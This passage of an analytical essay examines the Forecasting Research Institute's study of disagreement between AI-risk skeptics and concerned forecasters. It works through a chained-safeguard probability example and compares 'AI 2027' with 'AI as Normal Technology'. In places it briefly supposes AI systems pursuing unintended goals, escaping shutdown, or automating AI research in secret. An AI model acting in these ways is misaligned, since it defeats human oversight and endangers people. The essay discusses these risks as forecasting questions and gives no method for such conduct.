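Rosenberg and colleagues also conclude that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Blake told Wesley that theories usually fail when they meet reality, unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake compared the worried side's scenarios to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very skeptical of them.

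Wesley didn't accept that the argument was long. People are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley thought this "just isn't that hard to understand".

David Mathers, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary, made the more basic objection that trust in multi-step theory can't be called a general difference of worldview without knowing whether the concerned group trusts such theory on other subjects. If they trust it only on AI, they may be making a special exception for an idea they are attached to. FRI has no data on this, and Rosenberg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

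Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the style of argument follows from the position. Nobody has ever built artificial general intelligence or a technology that kills everyone, so a skeptic can point to the record. Anyone who predicts a break with the record needs a theory of why the future will be different. This is probably part of the explanation, and the skeptics also theorized when it helped their case. Kim, for example, argued that a very powerful AI would have little need to exterminate people.

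Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, thought two other points described the difference better: the concerned group sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right, and past frequencies are hard to apply to unprecedented events.

### Two ways to chain the same probabilities

Teshi, a concerned participant, called the skeptics' reasoning "default-success", in which humanity survives unless a series of things goes wrong. Teshi called the concerned group's reasoning "default-failure", in which humanity dies out unless a series of things goes right. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about the long chain of steps needed for extinction.

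Suppose two forecasters, Mara and Jonas, agree that four safeguards protect people from an AI catastrophe. The safeguards are that developers give AI the goals they intend, tests catch dangerous systems before release, governments stop careless companies, and people can shut down a system that misbehaves. Both forecasters give each safeguard a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. Jonas thinks a catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so he puts the risk at 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Mara thinks any single failure is enough, so she puts it at 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

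They agree on every step, yet Mara's estimate is 94 times Jonas's. Their whole disagreement is about how many safeguards have to fail.

| Safeguards that must fail, out of four | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One | 76% |
| Two | 35% |
| Three | 8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Thinking harder can push Jonas and Mara further apart. If each identifies four more safeguards with the same chance of failing, Jonas's estimate falls to 0.007% and Mara's rises to 94%. This may be one reason eight weeks of careful discussion did so little, since participants who add detail to their own chain become more confident in the answer they already had.

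Both calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control, with each safeguard 10% likely to fail, and an even chance that it is hard, with each 50% likely to fail. Each safeguard still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but the safeguards now tend to fail together. Jonas, who thinks all of them must fail, should raise his estimate to 3%, and Mara, who thinks one failure is enough, should lower hers to 64%. Forecasters who multiply step by step and ignore shared causes will therefore give estimates that are too low if they reason like Jonas and too high if they reason like Mara.

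How many safeguards must fail is a question about the world, so this difference could fit the parameter reading. But that number is very hard to observe. If a safeguard fails and nothing terrible follows, Jonas can say that the others held, and Mara can say that the AI was not yet powerful enough for the failure to matter.

### Does the inference hold?

The case for a difference of worldview works largely by elimination. Rosenberg and colleagues don't set it out formally, and they give long-term expectations a share of the credit, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

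1. Two months of discussion barely changed the forecasts.
2. Each side understood the other's arguments well enough.
3. Learning the answers to questions due by 2030 would close little of the gap.
4. If the sides disagreed only about facts concerning AI, discussion, understanding or those answers would have closed much of it.
5. So the sides differ in worldview.

Discussion barely changed the forecasts, but this is weak evidence of a difference in worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues write that people who disagree only about facts should change their minds when they learn a new one, but they also write that participants got little new evidence from reading and talking. Nobody on the forum could offer facts about the 2040s. Early reactions to GPT-4 from regulators and the public were new evidence, and they led some concerned participants to lower their forecasts.

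Karger doubts that more time would have led participants to agree. They spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 would have been enough. That counts against misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement, but people who expect different things of the 2040s would also still disagree after 1,000 hours.

The claim that the two sides understood each other is weakest on the concerned group's chain of steps to survival, which is central to FRI's account of how the worldviews differ. The skeptics left it out of their summaries of the other side, although Teshi explained it during the project and Wesley told Blake that very few of the ways things could go "leave humans alive". The survey asked for only three arguments, so they may have left it out because they thought it weak. But if some of them never understood it, part of the supposed difference of worldview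 is a misunderstanding.

The finding about questions due by 2030 is sound for single questions. As Karger acknowledges, FRI didn't find out how people would react to many answers at once, and better questions may exist.

The argument fails at its fourth premise. Even if discussion, understanding and the answers due by 2030 don't settle the disagreement, facts that arrive in 2045 could. The table compares what we would expect under each of the two remaining explanations.

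| Finding | Expected if the sides disagree about AI after 2030? | Expected if they differ in worldview? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion changed little | Yes | Yes |
| The best question due by 2030 closes about 5% of the gap | Yes | Yes |
| In 2022, people who feared AI more also feared pandemics and nuclear war more | Only if they think AI adds to those risks | Yes |
| Members of the same group read very fast economic growth in opposite ways | Yes, if they expect different kinds of AI | Not if each group shares one worldview |
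| The concerned group gave a higher chance to a very happy world | Yes, if they expect more powerful AI | Yes if the worldview is about speed of change, no if it is about fragility |

Of these results, only the correlation across risks suggests a difference of worldview, and it comes from the 2022 tournament. The questions in the 2023 study were almost entirely about AI, so there was little chance of finding a difference that goes beyond AI.

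The last row is also evidence about what the worldview might be. Karger noticed that the concerned group expected AI to turn out either terribly or very well, while the skeptics expected something in between. People who only thought the world was fragile would have little reason to be so hopeful about the good outcomes. The pattern fits better with a belief that change will be fast and large, and Karger concluded that "fast-moving or slow-moving" best describes what divides the groups.

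### What else could keep the sides apart?

The most serious alternative to a difference of worldview is a difference in long-run expectations. Much of what FRI calls worldview can be restated as a claim about coming decades, such as how quickly businesses will adopt AI or whether governments will act in time. The skeptics thought it much more likely than the concerned group did that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely. Karger took this as evidence about both long-run expectations and worldview, because that outcome depends on how well people can coordinate. He also took the skeptics' interest in lethal technology and in AI swinging elections as a sign that they think the world is resilient. But these events would change the skeptics' minds if they happened, which fits the parameter reading.

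If the two sides would agree after seeing the 2040s, their disagreement is about parameters; otherwise, they differ in how they read evidence. FRI could have come closer to testing this by asking participants to assume a detailed history up to 2050 and then forecast the rest of the century, but it asked only about separate events.

Loyalty could also explain part of the gap. Each group said it would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Karger called questions about such changes, in some sense, "trick cruxes", and took the answers as a sign of whom each group defers to or respects. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers as a guide to new evidence, which would be a judgment about reasoning rather than loyalty. The study can't separate these motives, because someone who trusts their friends' reasoning and someone who is loyal to their friends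 would give the same answers.

People can still take evidence from the other side seriously. Open Philanthropy, whose staff recommended many of the concerned participants, gave FRI a $75,000 prize for the 2022 tournament and called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It did this even though the low estimates came from superforecasters, and the concerned group would have learned little from superforecasters changing their minds.

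Temperament is a weaker explanation. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and wrote more emails, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But FRI didn't give participants personality tests, and the skeptics' habits have a simpler explanation. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, who had earned the title partly by working hard at forecasts, and FRI chose them for being collaborative and explaining themselves well. Even if the groups do differ in temperament, that might have given them different worldviews, so it wouldn't count against the idea that their worldviews differ.

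The way FRI chose participants is another reason to doubt that there are two opposing worldviews. FRI set out to recruit from the two extremes and skip people like the median AI expert of 2022, who gave 3%. If opinions run smoothly from one extreme to the other, a study that recruits only from the ends will still find two camps. Rosenberg and colleagues say that disagreement within the groups suggests the study measured many sets of views about AI risk rather than two.

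Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about how much the selection of skeptics matters. A participant pointed out that failing to convince superforecasters chosen for their skepticism is very different from failing to convince randomly chosen ones. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that the result is still somewhat informative, because the skeptics could have started low and moved up a few points as the debate exposed holes in their thinking. Another reader added that the superforecasters of 2022 weren't chosen for skepticism and hadn't moved much either. These replies are fair and support the finding that argument alone rarely changes forecasts, but they don't show that the two groups hold distinct worldviews.

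### Does the finding carry over to "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"?

The best-known dispute about AI's future since then has been between two publications from April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They wrote that their goal was "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition".

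Few of FRI's 22 participants could have belonged to either camp, because the collaboration ended almost two years before the two pieces appeared and most of the skeptics were generalist forecasters. FRI's study therefore applies to this dispute only by analogy.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for gaining knowledge, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. Opposing worldviews can each seem almost self-evident to the people who hold them. Because the parts of a worldview reinforce one another, Narayanan and Kapoor think that mixing opposing positions tends to produce an inconsistent one, and that if their own position is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong.

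Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new AI models shouldn't change anyone's mind about their view, whether the models are disappointments or breakthroughs. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing quickly, because companies, laws and habits take time to adapt. So they found it strange that some readers warmed to their view after being disappointed by GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. FRI's skeptics likewise saw many AI milestones as little reason to change their minds.

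The camps disagree even about what has already happened. Some people think AI is spreading at record speed, and often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it apparently had only 200 million a year later, and that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They add that each side seems to grow more certain as more data comes out. This is better evidence for the worldview reading than anything in FRI's study, because the facts are available now and the sides still draw opposite conclusions. Part of the disagreement is about words, though, since one side measures how many people have access to AI and the other measures how they use it.

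Other parts of the dispute look more like a disagreement about events. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". But the disagreement it describes is about a prediction with a date, that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes it vastly more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement isn't a crux for them, because they think outside bottlenecks would still limit what AI could do. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens, which makes it a crux by FRI's definition.

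They have also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. People can check this prediction sooner. By the summer of 2026, AI had roughly matched strong human teams, so the prediction could soon fail.

Members of the two camps met for two days in July 2025 at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, and looked for near-term points on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement, though its authors still "(wildly!) disagree" about the long run.

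| Subject | Both camps | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Some tests show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean the real work is easy to automate |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Probably fixed within ten years | Likely to take much longer |
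| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and people will do many jobs better for at least 50 years |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, but other controls can manage the effects |
| AI that automates AI research | Dangerous if it happens in secret | Likely to bring rapid gains | Outside bottlenecks may limit it |

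They also agree on several policies, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and not giving AI control of critical systems. Like FRI's participants, they agree about the next few years but disagree deeply about what happens after that.

Both camps can be wrong about something they agree on. The authors also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. If AI does this years earlier than they expected, both camps will have underestimated AI progress, and we will learn little from that error about which of them is right about the 2030s.

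The essay also contains an agreement that FRI's two groups never reached. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. The camps therefore largely agree on what strong AGI by 2035 would mean but disagree about whether it will come, as we would expect on the parameter reading. FRI's participants almost all agreed that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the risk still differed more than a hundredfold.

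The agreement covers whether the world would stay normal, not whether people would survive, and the camps still disagree about whether controls would hold against a system much smarter than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI can become strong AGI only through long contact with the real world, not in a laboratory, so the two sides could disagree about whether it had arrived. They think detailed scenarios of 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only within the other camp's worldview. FRI's skeptics, most of them superforecasters, were willing to put probabilities on distant events. Their method was closer to the concerned group's than Narayanan and Kapoor's is to that of *AI 2027*, even though the skeptics and the concerned group gave very different risk estimates.
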